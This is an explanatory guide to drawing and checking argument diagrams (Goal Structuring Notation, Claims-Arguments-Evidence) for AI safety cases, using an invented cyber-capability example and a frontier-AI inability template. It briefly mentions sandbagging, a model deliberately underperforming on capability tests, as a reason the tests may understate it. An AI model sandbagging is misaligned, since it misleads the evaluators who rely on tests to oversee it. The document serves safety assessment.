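# Argument diagrams for AI risk: how to draw, check and compare them

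## What an argument diagram is and how AI risk came to be drawn in one

An argument diagram is a drawing of a piece of reasoning. Each statement has its own box, and arrows show which statements support which. The main claim is usually at the top, with the reasons for it underneath and the evidence at the bottom. Philosophers and lawyers have drawn arguments this way for generations. Since the 1990s, safety engineers have used such diagrams to set out safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a railway, an aircraft or a medical device is safe enough to use. AI researchers borrowed the practice from the engineers, and they also use it to draw arguments that advanced AI is dangerous.

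Suppose a company is about to release an AI assistant, and a manager there writes this:

> The assistant is safe enough for public release. It can't carry out a serious cyber-attack, since it failed all 40 of the hacking tasks we gave it. And our staff will stop anyone who tries to misuse it.

The paragraph reads well enough. Here is the same argument as boxes and arrows (call it diagram A), where each arrow means "supports":

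```
               +---------------------------------+
               | A1  The assistant is safe       |
               |     enough for public release.  |
               +---------------------------------+
                    ^                       ^
                    |                       |
+-----------------------------+   +-----------------------------+
| A2  It cannot carry out a   |   | A3  Staff will stop anyone  |
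|     serious cyber-attack.   |   |     who tries to misuse it. |
+-----------------------------+   +-----------------------------+
               ^
               |
+-----------------------------+
| E1  It failed all 40 of the |
|     hacking tasks.          |
+-----------------------------+
```

The manager gives no reason to believe A3, the claim about staff, such as how many conversations they read or how fast they act. This gap is easy to miss in the paragraph because A3 itself supports A1, but the diagram shows nothing under A3.

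There is also a gap between the middle row and the top. Suppose A2 and A3 are both true. A1 still doesn't follow, because the assistant might do harm in some other way, for instance by giving bad medical advice to people who mean no harm at all. The manager was relying on a premise that the paragraph never states, and it needs a box of its own:

> A4: Cyber-attacks by the assistant and misuse by its users are the only ways in which the release could cause unacceptable harm.

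A4 is probably the most doubtful statement in the argument, and a reader can easily miss that the paragraph depends on it.

### The parts of an argument

A claim is a true-or-false statement that the author puts forward as true. "Cyber-security" can't go in a claim box because it is a topic. A1 is the main claim of diagram A, and A2 is a leaf claim, which evidence supports directly. Evidence is information, such as a test record or inspection report, that the author offers in support of a claim. An inference step is the move from the boxes below to the box above. The arrows from A2 and A3 up to A1 form one step, because the manager needs both.

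An assumption is a statement that the author relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is the current rulebook for the most common notation in safety engineering, and it has a separate symbol for assumptions. If the manager marks A4 with this symbol, readers know that the company chose to take it on trust. They can't tell whether the empty space under the unmarked A3 is a choice or an oversight.

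Context is the information that fixes what the claims mean, such as which version of the assistant they cover, who can use it and what counts as "serious". It can change how strong an argument is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case in which "unacceptable risk" means at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. When A1 is read with that definition, 40 failed hacking tasks look like very thin evidence, but they might be enough if the standard is "no worse than the products already on sale".

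A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion, which may still be true. The usual example of undercutting is an object that looks red. Someone who learns that the room has red lighting can no longer conclude from the object's appearance that it is red, but it may still be red, since red objects also look red in red light.

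Both kinds can apply to A2. If an outside tester gets the assistant to break into a company's live servers, that rebuts A2. If all 40 tasks needed an internet connection and the test machine had none, that undercuts the step from E1 to A2. The assistant would have failed however capable it was, so its failures are not evidence of how capable it is, but A2 may still be true.

The two call for different repairs. After the break-in the company has to drop A2 or change the assistant, but after the discovery about the test machine it only has to rerun the test. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, adds the undermining defeater, a reason to think the evidence itself is wrong, such as a scoring script that recorded successes as failures. Usage varies, and SCSC sometimes uses "undercuts" where Pollock would have said "rebuts".

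### Why arguments about risk fall short of proof

In a deductive step, if the statements below are true, the claim above must be true, and no defeater discovered later can change that. In an inductive step, as safety engineers use the term, the statements below make the claim more believable but don't guarantee it. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic.

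The step from E1 to A2 is of this kind, and so is nearly every step from evidence to a claim. Rushby points out that nobody can test every path through even a moderately large piece of software. Testing an AI assistant exhaustively is even harder, because it accepts any text.

Whether the steps between claims should also be inductive is a matter of dispute. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that they should not. He writes an inductive step as

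*p₁* AND *p₂* AND … AND *pₙ* SUGGESTS *c*

and observes that if the step is any good at all, some missing premise *a* would repair it:

*a* AND *p₁* AND *p₂* AND … AND *pₙ* IMPLIES *c*

The other premises may need small adjustments to fit with *a*. In diagram A, the missing premise is A4. If the author knows anything about *a*, it is irresponsible to leave it out. If the author knows nothing about *a*, nobody can say how large the gap is. Rushby therefore concludes that an author shouldn't leave an inductive step between claims and hope that the gap is small.

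One objection is that the list of missing premises never ends. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, unless someone has clamped it, or is hammering one end flat, and so on. On this view, every step about the real world is inductive, even if its author calls it deductive. Rushby concedes that an unknown condition could always make a step fail, but doubts that labelling every step inductive for that reason helps anyone. He also grants that deductive steps may be very hard to write, but replies that the difficulty may be real and that a looser argument only hides it.

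Rushby's position seems right as drafting advice, even for someone who accepts the objection. Writing A4 down doesn't remove any doubt, but it moves the doubt from an arrow to a box, where a reader can challenge it. The drawback is that the premise needed to repair an argument about AI is often a very strong claim, such as "There is no other way for this to go badly wrong", which is hard to believe about a general-purpose system.

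### From Toulmin to frontier AI

The notations that engineers use today descend from Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought that formal logic neglected most of the reasoning people actually do, and he divided an argument into six parts. The grounds are the evidence for the claim, and the warrant is the rule that justifies inferring the claim from the grounds, for example "a system that fails tasks of this kind can't mount a serious attack". Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" states how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal lists the circumstances in which the claim fails.

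Engineers kept Toulmin's warrant but largely dropped his qualifier, as Rushby notes, so most safety diagrams don't show how strong each step is. Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence altogether, because Toulmin was thinking of subjects such as ethics, where people may not share any premises.

Safety cases have a separate origin in industrial disasters. Britain's nuclear industry began writing them for its designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that the people who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, with regulators setting goals and leaving the methods open. Two years later, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, the inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable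 offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes.

Early safety cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for emergency shutdown, and they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. These arguments were still written in prose, and in 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid complained that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument.

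They were among the developers of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) at the University of York, where it began in the early 1990s. The consultancy Adelard developed the main alternative, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Companies and academics spent four years agreeing on common rules for GSN, which appeared as Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). The second version, in 2018, made clarifications and minor corrections. The third, in 2021, added symbols for challenges, so that authors can draw a defeater next to what it attacks.

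Better notation did not guarantee better safety cases. A British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) cites both this finding and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's argument that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hawkins, who works at York himself, thinks that the existing notations are good enough and that engineers need to look for challenges to each part of the argument as they write it.

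The method reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in 2024. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that academics, governments and AI developers had all recently taken an interest in it. They describe a safety case as having four components: an objective (what "safe enough" requires), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. An assurance case has the same purpose for any important property, such as security. For the systems of that time, they sketched an inability argument, which is an argument that the system is safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm. A2 is a small example of one. They wrote that developers of more capable systems would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

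### Two uses, and who has to persuade whom

In a safety case, the burden of proof falls on the developer. Buhl and colleagues start from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it isn't, so every gap in the argument counts against release. If the manager can find no evidence for A3, the company should not release the assistant based on diagram A. The claim that the system is safe also covers every way it could cause unacceptable harm, so one route that nobody thought of is enough to make the claim false.

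An argument that advanced AI is dangerous has a different logical shape. For example, an author might argue that companies will build systems far more capable than people, that some of those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will be unable to stop them. The author needs to show only one route to disaster, but every step on it has to hold. A critic who refutes one step defeats that route, though the author may still have another.

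Nobody has settled who carries the burden of proof in arguments about AI risk. A reader who presumes that a technology is harmless until shown otherwise will want strong support for every step. Another reader may think that a 5% chance of catastrophe is reason enough to stop, and will accept several steps that are merely plausible. The author therefore has to state how likely the conclusion is supposed to be, or the two readers will judge different arguments. The evidence also differs, because a developer can test a particular assistant, while much of the argument about danger concerns systems that nobody has built and has to rest on forecasts, analogies and experiments with weaker systems.

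A good safety diagram covers every route to harm and supports its claim about each one with evidence. A good diagram of the danger argument breaks the reasoning into steps small enough that a sceptic can identify the one they reject. If either kind of argument fails, the opposite conclusion doesn't follow, so a company that can't complete its safety case hasn't shown that its assistant is dangerous.

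### Four meanings of quality

People who call a diagram "good" may mean any of four things, and a diagram can do well on one while failing another.

A diagram has correct form if it obeys the rules of its notation. Every claim box holds a statement that could be true or false, no claim ends up supporting itself, and any line of argument that stops before reaching evidence is marked as such. Diagram A breaks the last rule at A3. The manager could add the missing mark in a minute, but that wouldn't make the assistant any safer.

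Strength of support is how much reason the evidence and the steps give for believing the main claim. SCSC warns that using GSN to set out an argument "does not establish the truth of that argument". A program can check much of the form, but someone who knows about hacking has to judge whether 40 hacking tasks reveal much about serious cyber-attacks.

A diagram is faithful if it matches what its author believes and the author's reasons for believing it. Suppose the manager is relaxed about the release mainly because three rivals already sell more capable assistants. Diagram A leaves that reason out, so a reviewer could completely refute A2 without changing the manager's mind. SCSC has a similar requirement called veracity, which is that the diagram should reflect the true state of the evidence and reasoning when the author wrote it. Strengthening an argument can also make its diagram less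 faithful. Someone who turns another person's essay into a diagram will be tempted to fix the weak steps, which produces a better argument than the one the essayist made.

A diagram is useful if it helps a reader understand the argument, find its faults or make a better decision than they would have made with the prose alone. Usefulness depends on the reader. A specialist reviewer may need all 200 boxes of a diagram that is no use to a board member with ten minutes to read it. Usefulness is also the one meaning that nobody can assess by inspecting the boxes, since it takes an experiment with people. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that even safety cases as a whole work, although most practitioners believe they do.

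## Drawing an argument in Goal Structuring Notation

The manager's sketch had only one kind of box and one kind of arrow, so it couldn't show whether the gap under A3 was deliberate, and it had no place for a definition. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has symbols for deliberate gaps and for definitions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group maintains the notation. The core of Version 3 has six symbols, one extra mark and two kinds of arrow.

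### Symbols and arrows

| Symbol | Shape | What the author puts in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | rectangle | one claim, as a full sentence |
| Strategy | parallelogram | a short description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | circle | the name of an item of evidence |
| Context | box with rounded ends | a definition, or a reference to a document that fixes what a claim means |
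| Assumption | oval with an "A" | a statement that the author relies on and deliberately doesn't support |
| Justification | oval with a "J" | the reason for a choice that the author made |
| Undeveloped mark | hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | nothing: it shows that the line of argument stops there |

The name "goal" is confusing because a GSN goal is a claim that is true or false, not something to aim for. The diamond is also easy to confuse with the assumption symbol, since neither has anything underneath. Authors use a diamond, which A3 lacked, to admit that a line of argument is missing, rather than ask readers to take the statement on trust.

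The SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it, so it points the opposite way from the arrows in the manager's sketch. The InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and usually runs sideways. Only these connections are legal:

| From | SupportedBy can lead to | InContextOf can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | goal, strategy, solution | context, assumption, justification |
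| Strategy | goal | context, assumption, justification |

In the core notation, arrows start only from goals and strategies. An author who wants to defend an assumption therefore has to redraw it as a goal. A strategy can't lead straight to a solution, because a solution is evidence, which has to support a claim, and a strategy isn't a claim. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, give linking a strategy directly to a solution as an example of a mistake that software can catch.

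One item can support several goals, but no goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals. Several arrows leaving the same goal represent a single claim that the items below are together enough to establish it. The arrows don't show whether one of the items would have been enough alone.

### Kelly's six steps

In his 1998 doctoral thesis, Tim Kelly, one of GSN's developers at York, set out a six-step method for drawing an argument from the top down. SCSC explains it with a running example about a factory press. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) suggest the same steps for AI projects, and they want developers to use them to argue for fairness and explainability as well as safety.

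Suppose a team at the manager's company sets the sketch aside and argues for one narrower claim about cyber-attacks. The company, the model and the tests are invented. From here on, "diagram A" refers to the team's drawing.

Step 1 is to state the goal, and the choice is how much to claim. The team settles on this:

> G0: The deployed model gives novice attackers no material help beyond public tools.

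An easy mistake is to write down an activity, such as "Test whether the model helps novices". The team could finish that activity and find that the model helps novices a great deal, so finishing it doesn't support the argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, on ASEMS Online, also rules out requirements and aspirations, such as "The model must not help novices".

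Another mistake is to jump ahead and put a supporting detail in the top goal. SCSC's example is "Interlocks fitted to machinery", when the real point is that some risk is now lower. For the team, the equivalent would be "The model refuses requests for hacking help", which might be true while novices still get help by rewording their requests. SCSC also calls for one claim per box. If G0 covered novices and professionals together, a reader couldn't tell which evidence was about which group.

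Step 2 is to state the goal's basis, which means whatever a reader has to know before judging it. Here the author chooses which terms to pin down. Ordinary words need no definition, and SCSC even lets an author leave "safe" undefined in a top goal, since the argument underneath spells out what it amounts to. "Novice" and "material help" are riskier, because two readers could both accept G0 while picturing different attackers. The team attaches two contexts:

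> C1: Version 2.1 of the model, as customers receive it
>
> C2: Glossary for "novice", "material help" and "public tools"

The glossary defines material help as help that lets a novice finish an attack they couldn't otherwise have finished.

A context also applies to everything beneath its goal, which saves repetition but makes it harder to notice when a term changes meaning lower down. SCSC describes an argument that makes a claim about "software" at the top but supports it only with claims about application software, leaving out the operating system. The other common fault at this step is putting evidence in a context box. If the team attached its test scores to G0 as context, the scores would look like background information, and a reviewer might not ask whether they were good enough.

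Step 3 is to choose a strategy. SCSC advises asking what would convince the reader that the goal is true. The author can divide the claim, for instance by arguing that a system is safe because each of its parts is, or restate it in terms closer to the evidence. The press example uses two strategies side by side. The author deals with every known hazard and also shows that the press complies with every relevant standard.

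The team has several options. It could divide G0 by type of attack. It could run a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. It decides to test the model itself, and writes:

> Str1: Argument by appeal to test failures and to how thorough the tests were

A strategy's wording should not include a claim. "Argument by appeal to our thorough tests" contains the claim that the tests were thorough, and GSN gives the author no way to support a claim inside a strategy box. SCSC's check is to delete every strategy and see whether the argument is still complete. In CAE, by contrast, the author has to state in the argument node why the support is enough.

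Step 4 is to state the strategy's basis. Str1 mentions tests, so the reader needs to know what the model had to do in them. The strategy also depends on a fact about the attackers, and the team expects someone to ask why it didn't run the trial:

> C3: List of the tasks for which a novice would need help
>
> As1: Novice attackers work without an expert's help.
>
> J1: A trial with real novices would teach people how to attack computer systems.

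At this step, the team decides whether to argue for a statement or ask readers to accept it. The team has no evidence about who novice attackers work with, so it labels As1 as an assumption. Putting As1 in a context box would be a mistake because it would look like a definition. SCSC shows the same mistake in an example where "System has no common mode failures" is entered as context for a claim about a low failure rate. An assumption, like a context, applies to everything below it, while a justification applies only to the box it is attached to. J1 explains a decision but gives no reason to believe G0.

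Step 5 is to elaborate the strategy, which means writing the goals that it calls for:

> G1: The model fails the tasks a novice would need help with.
>
> G2: The tests drew out what the model can do.

The team needs G2 because a model can fail a test for two reasons. It may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have run the test badly.

The author has to judge how large a step in reasoning to leave between one goal and the next, and the usual mistake is to make it too large. In the press example, it isn't obvious why "the press is acceptably safe" should follow from "a safety cage surrounds the drive belts". SCSC adds an intermediate goal, the claim that the press's drive machinery is unlikely enough to trap an operator's hands. The author then returns to step 1 for each new goal to check its wording, terms and strategy.

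Step 6 is to end each branch with evidence. The team puts automated test scores (E1) and a report from outside expert testers (E2) under G1. Under G2 it puts the results after extra training on the tasks (E3), since a model that still fails after that training probably had little hidden ability.

The person drawing the diagram has to decide when a goal is simple enough for evidence to support it directly. There is no right number of levels, and neighbouring branches can end at different depths. In the press example, the claim about the safety cage needs one more goal before it reaches an inspection report, while the claim that the press will halt if someone tampers with the cage needs a longer explanation. The mistake is to stop too early. In an example from SCSC, the goal that a plant meets a "defence in depth" requirement has nothing under it except "Plant design", so a reader who opens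 the plant design still doesn't know what to look for.

SCSC's remedy is to match the lowest goal exactly to what the evidence shows, preferably with one goal for each item. The team instead connects E1 and E2 directly to G1, so readers can't see what each contributes, or whether G1 would still be supported if E2 turned out to be worthless. Adding two goals, one for the scores and one for the outside experts' findings, would fix this but would make the diagram bigger.

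### When the evidence falls short

Authors often reach the bottom of a branch and find that the evidence doesn't cover the claim. SCSC tells them to weaken the lowest claim until the evidence supports it, then check whether the claims that depend on it need weakening too. Suppose the extra training behind E3 covered only half of the tasks. G2 would have to become "The tests drew out what the model can do on the tasks in the first half of the list", and G0 would have to become narrower too. It's tempting to change only G2, because G0 is the sentence the company wants to publish.

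Early in a project there may be no evidence. ASEMS Online recommends drawing the diagram anyway, because it shows which evidence the project will need. Assumptions can stand in for the missing evidence until tests and analyses provide it.

If the author instead starts with test reports that nobody has connected to any claim, they can work from the bottom up. They write a goal for each report stating what it shows, look for a higher goal that several of these goals would support, and then read back down to check that they do support it. SCSC recommends this only for people experienced with GSN, because it takes some skill to see which claims will combine into something useful. The author also has to avoid distorting what a report shows to fit the claim they hoped to reach.

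### Diagram A as a picture and as prose

Here is the team's finished argument. Downward arrows are SupportedBy and sideways arrows are InContextOf.

```
          +-----------------------------------------------+
          | G0  The deployed model gives novice attackers |--> C1, C2
          |     no material help beyond public tools.     |
          +-----------------------------------------------+
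                                  |
                                  v
          / Str1  Argument by appeal to test failures and /--> C3, As1, J1
          /       to how thorough the tests were          /
                |                                   |
                v                                   v
+-------------------------------+   +-------------------------------+
| G1  The model fails the tasks |   | G2  The tests drew out what   |
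|     for which a novice would  |   |     the model can do.         |
|     need help.                |   |                               |
+-------------------------------+   +-------------------------------+
        |               |                           |
        v               v                           v
( E1 Automated ) ( E2 Report of )   ( E3 Results after extra        )
( test scores  ) ( outside      )   ( training on the tasks         )
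(              ) ( expert team  )   (                               )
```

Without the strategy and the items at the side, six boxes remain (G0, G1, G2, E1, E2 and E3). Five links join them: G0 to G1, G0 to G2, G1 to E1, G1 to E2, and G2 to E3.

The same argument also works as structured prose:

> **G0.** The deployed model gives novice attackers no material help beyond public tools. "The deployed model" means version 2.1, as customers receive it, and the glossary defines the other terms. The argument for G0 is based on test failures and on how thorough the tests were. One assumption is that novice attackers work without an expert's help. The team didn't run a trial with real novices, because that would teach people how to attack computer systems. G0 follows from G1 and G2 together. **G1.** The model fails the tasks a novice would need help with, as given in the task list. The evidence is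 the automated test scores (E1) and the report of an outside expert testing team (E2). **G2.** The tests revealed what the model can do. The evidence is the results after extra training on the tasks (E3).

The prose leaves nothing out, and it may be easier to read for an argument this small. Wei and colleagues see problems with prose in larger cases, because engineers don't always write clearly and cross-references interrupt the argument when one test report supports claims in several chapters. They helped create GSN, so they aren't neutral. ASEMS Online takes the milder position that a safety case in another form isn't necessarily worse. Experiments can test whether readers judge an argument better from a diagram.

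Turning prose into a diagram is harder than turning a diagram into prose. SCSC suggests marking each claim, assumption and item of evidence in the text with a coloured highlighter, then working out the links between them before drawing the diagram. The links are likely to take the most time, because writers often put two claims next to each other without saying whether one supports the other, and the person drawing the diagram has to decide.

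### Drawing a challenge

Wei and colleagues noted in 2019 that GSN had no specific means of showing a counter-argument. Version 3 later added one, called the "dialectic extension". An objector draws a new goal or solution and connects it to its target with a dashed arrow, which SCSC calls Challenges. The target can be any box or any arrow, including another Challenges arrow. A cross over a box or arrow marks it as defeated.

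A solution used as a challenge refers directly to counter-evidence. A goal used as a challenge is a counter-claim, which the objector must support before the challenge is complete. SCSC calls a challenge from a goal a rebuttal and a challenge from a solution an undercut, whereas Pollock's use of these terms depends on what the objection attacks. SCSC's advice on reviewing arguments is much closer to Pollock's usage, and the group acknowledges the clash and promises to resolve it in the next version.

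An objector has to aim at the right target. Suppose an engineer finds a log showing that the extra training behind E3 stopped after one hour. The results in E3 are genuine, so it would be wrong to cross out E3. The weak point is the step from E3 to G2:

```
+-------------------------------+
| G2  The tests drew out what   |
|     the model can do.         |
+-------------------------------+
               |
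               X < - - - - - - - ( CE1 Log showing that     )
               |                 ( training stopped after   )
               v                 ( one hour                 )
( E3 Results after extra        )
( training on the tasks         )
```

The engineer can target this arrow because it is the only one under G2. Two goals support G0, and SCSC treats the arrows under a goal as one indivisible step, so an objection to the inference from G1 and G2 to G0 has to target Str1. If the team had left Str1 out, the objector would have had to add it first.

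If the team has a chart showing that the model's scores stopped rising after forty minutes, it can reply by drawing a second challenge, aimed at the first. If the second challenge succeeds, the cross moves from the SupportedBy arrow to the engineer's Challenges arrow, and E3 supports G2 again.

If the team has no such chart, someone must decide how much of the argument is affected, and GSN has no rule for this. SCSC leaves it to expert judgement and asks for the reasoning in the accompanying text. In one of its examples, a goal loses one of its three supporting goals but still holds in a weaker form. The arrows mean only that the three goals together are enough, so a reader couldn't have known from the diagram that one of them was dispensable. In diagram A, G2 is needed because without it, the failures in E1 and E2 might only reflect poor testing. G0 could still be true, but the diagram would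 give little reason to believe it.

SCSC allows authors to leave challenges in the finished diagram, either to show how they answered an objection or to record a doubt they have decided to accept. The second use seems especially valuable, since a diagram could show no doubts either because the argument is strong or because nobody looked for weaknesses.

Version 3 also has a symbol, a small solid square, that links to a separate argument about how far to trust a source or a step. The square goes on an arrow or on a box that refers to a document. In SCSC's example of an insulin pump, the main argument covers the pump's hazards, and a separate one covers whether to trust the design documents, including whether a bug in the word processor could have corrupted them. This keeps detail that most readers never need out of the main diagram.

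### Modules

A diagram with hundreds of boxes won't fit on a page, and several teams may need to work on it at once. GSN therefore lets authors split an argument into modules. When one module relies on a claim that another module argues for, the author draws an "away goal", which repeats the claim word for word and names that other module.

In diagram A, the company could move G2 into its own module, maintained by the people who specialise in getting the best performance out of a model in tests. Other safety arguments about the same model could then cite G2 without repeating the support for it. If the specialists improved their methods, they would update one module, and the other teams would only have to check that their own arguments still held. A module's author can also publish its main claims and keep the rest private, though outsiders then can't check the private part. SCSC intends this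 to protect commercial secrets, but a company might also want to hide the details of an attack.

Two modules that are each sound can still form a faulty argument when combined. SCSC asks authors to check that the claim one module offers matches the claim the other needs, and that both rest on compatible contexts and assumptions. In its example, a goal has to hold seven days a week, but the module supporting it has a context that limits it to Monday to Friday. The relevant contexts may be several levels above the borrowed goal, so matching the wording of the two goals isn't enough.

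### Patterns

Many arguments have the same shape. A pattern is a goal structure with blanks in it, which an author fills in for a particular system. A pattern based on diagram A might start like this:

> {Model} gives {type of attacker} no material help beyond {existing tools}.

GSN has extra symbols for the parts of a pattern that vary. A solid ball on an arrow means the branch repeats as often as necessary, a hollow ball means the branch is optional, and a solid diamond marks a choice, such as one of three supporting goals. The author has to fill in or remove all of these before publishing the finished argument.

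A variant called a template lists the values for the blanks in a table. SCSC shows one for aircraft software. The fuel-control software can contribute to two hazards in five ways, and the brake-control software can contribute to three. A single drawing covers all of them, with a table of the systems, hazards and contributions. This avoids pages of nearly identical boxes, but when a cell is blank, the reader may not know whether it doesn't apply or someone forgot to fill it in.

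Using a pattern saves the work of inventing a structure each time, and people can learn from it which claims earlier authors found easy to forget. Burr and Leslie say that a well-established pattern can also help an industry settle on common standards. A regulator who has seen the same structure many times also knows where to look for problems.

An author may fill in the blanks without checking whether the argument still works. Suppose the company reuses its pattern and enters "professional criminals" as the type of attacker. Every box is still filled and the sentences still make sense, but professionals need help with different tasks from novices, so C3 is now the wrong list. As1 is probably false as well, since professionals often are experts or can hire them. Even changing only the model can weaken the argument, because the kind of extra training that brought out the old model's abilities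 may not work on the new one.

SCSC tries to prevent this by asking for a written description with every pattern. The description should state when the pattern applies, what it assumes, what work remains after someone fills it in, and what mistakes people tend to make with it. This is sensible, but the description only helps authors who read it, and SCSC gives no figures on how many do.

ASEMS Online warns that poor use of GSN can give an "unrealistic impression of rigour", and that reviewers find it harder to notice what a diagram leaves out than to check what it contains. A borrowed pattern probably makes both problems worse, because whoever wrote it has already chosen the boxes, and the user can fill them all in without asking whether the new system needs a box that the old one didn't.

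## Drawing the case that an AI system is safe enough

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose unacceptable cyber risk. In SCSC's vocabulary, this template is a pattern. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the AI Security Institute in 2025. They drew the argument in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the main alternative to GSN.

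### Blocks and side-claims

In a CAE diagram, claims go in ovals and evidence goes in boxes. Between a claim and its support there is an argument node, a parallelogram where the author explains why the support is enough. According to Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, every argument node follows one of five standard forms, known as blocks. Three of them matter most for inability arguments:

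| Block | What the author does | What the side-claim has to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposition | splits a claim into narrower ones | the narrower claims are together enough for the original |
| Substitution | replaces a claim with one that is easier to check | the replacement captures what matters in the original |
| Evidence incorporation | supports a claim directly with evidence | the evidence is a good guide to whether the claim is true |

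A side-claim states the condition under which the step works. Like any other claim, it can be false, and an author can support it with its own branch. In the manager's first sketch, the missing premise A4 (that cyber-attacks and misuse are the only routes to unacceptable harm) would be the side-claim of a decomposition.

Authors differ on when to write a side-claim. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues omit it when the subclaims logically imply the claim. They also don't require one for evidence incorporation, because the argument node already explains why the evidence is good enough. Barrett and colleagues write one for evidence incorporation too, which seems wise for AI because so many objections concern the gap between a test and real use.

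### From cyber risk down to a test score

The template's main branch starts with claim C1.1, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A full safety case would also include similar claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" numerically, because they think that tying test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve.

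Here is one path down the branch, in simplified wording. "Uplift" means making an attacker as effective as someone from a more skilled tier.

```
CLAIM                                      SIDE-CLAIM FOR THE STEP

C1.1  Deploying the AI system does not
      pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  |                                        C2.x  Every attack is either
  v                                              conventional or novel.
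C2.1  It gives attackers no uplift in
      conventional attacks.
  |                                        C3.x  These are the right risk
  v                                              models to assess.
C3.1  It gives technical non-experts no
      uplift in attacks on infrastructure.
  |                                        C4.x  The tasks and thresholds
  v                                              are adequate.
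C4.1  It stays below the threshold on
      tasks about finding weaknesses.
  |                                        C6.x  The test settings cover
  v                                              the risk model.
C6.1  It stays below the threshold in
      one particular test setting.
  |                                        C7.x  The testers drew out what
  v                                              the system can do.
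C7.1  It scored below the threshold
      when the testers ran the test.
  |
  v
Evidence: the scores and an independent review of them
```

Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for the first side-claim, C2.x, on the grounds that conventional and novel attacks are opposites. But their glossary defines a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are well understood and already in use, and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that criminals have started using but defenders don't yet understand fits neither definition. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would easily fix this, but even a side-claim that looks true by definition needs checking against the definitions.

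The next step splits conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In C3.1, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with at most $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. Developers can't assess every combination, so the authors ask them to assess at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. This assumes that a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The assumption is less reliable for AI than for people, because a model can fail at simple tasks and still do well at ones experts find hard.

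Testing C3.1 directly would mean attacking real infrastructure, so the developer uses proxy tasks, where success should correlate with success in a real attack. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to break into a practice target and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Each set has a threshold score, which might be that of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' experience. To choose the threshold, the developer needs to know how people of different skill levels score using only internet search for help.

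The side-claim C4.x has its own branch, with one claim that the tasks are adequate and another that the thresholds are adequate. Experiments with people and expert opinion support both claims.

The developer then has to choose how to run the tasks. An automated test lets the system work alone, a second kind of test lets a person give it hints, and an uplift study measures how well people do with the system's help. One setting may not be enough. For example, a skilled attacker could build the system into an agent that is more effective than the attacker would be using chat, and a chat-based uplift study would miss that.

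The last claim, C7.1, is about what happened in a test. It supports C6.1, the higher claim about what the system can do, only if the testers drew out the system's abilities (C7.x). Goemans and colleagues split C7.x into two claims: that the testers tried hard enough, and that the system wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Fine-tuning (extra training on examples of success) is evidence for both. G2 and E3 serve the same purpose in diagram A.

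### Novel attacks and the seven-day claim

The claim on the other branch, C2.2, is that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on what the developer does after release. They call for evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and has an emergency protocol for taking the system offline promptly.

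This evidence can't establish C2.2 as worded. A developer who notices a new attack and shuts the system down has limited the damage, but the attack still happened. The evidence would better fit a claim that novel attacks won't cause unacceptable harm before the developer stops them. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know how fast "promptly" is and how much harm an attack could do in the meantime.

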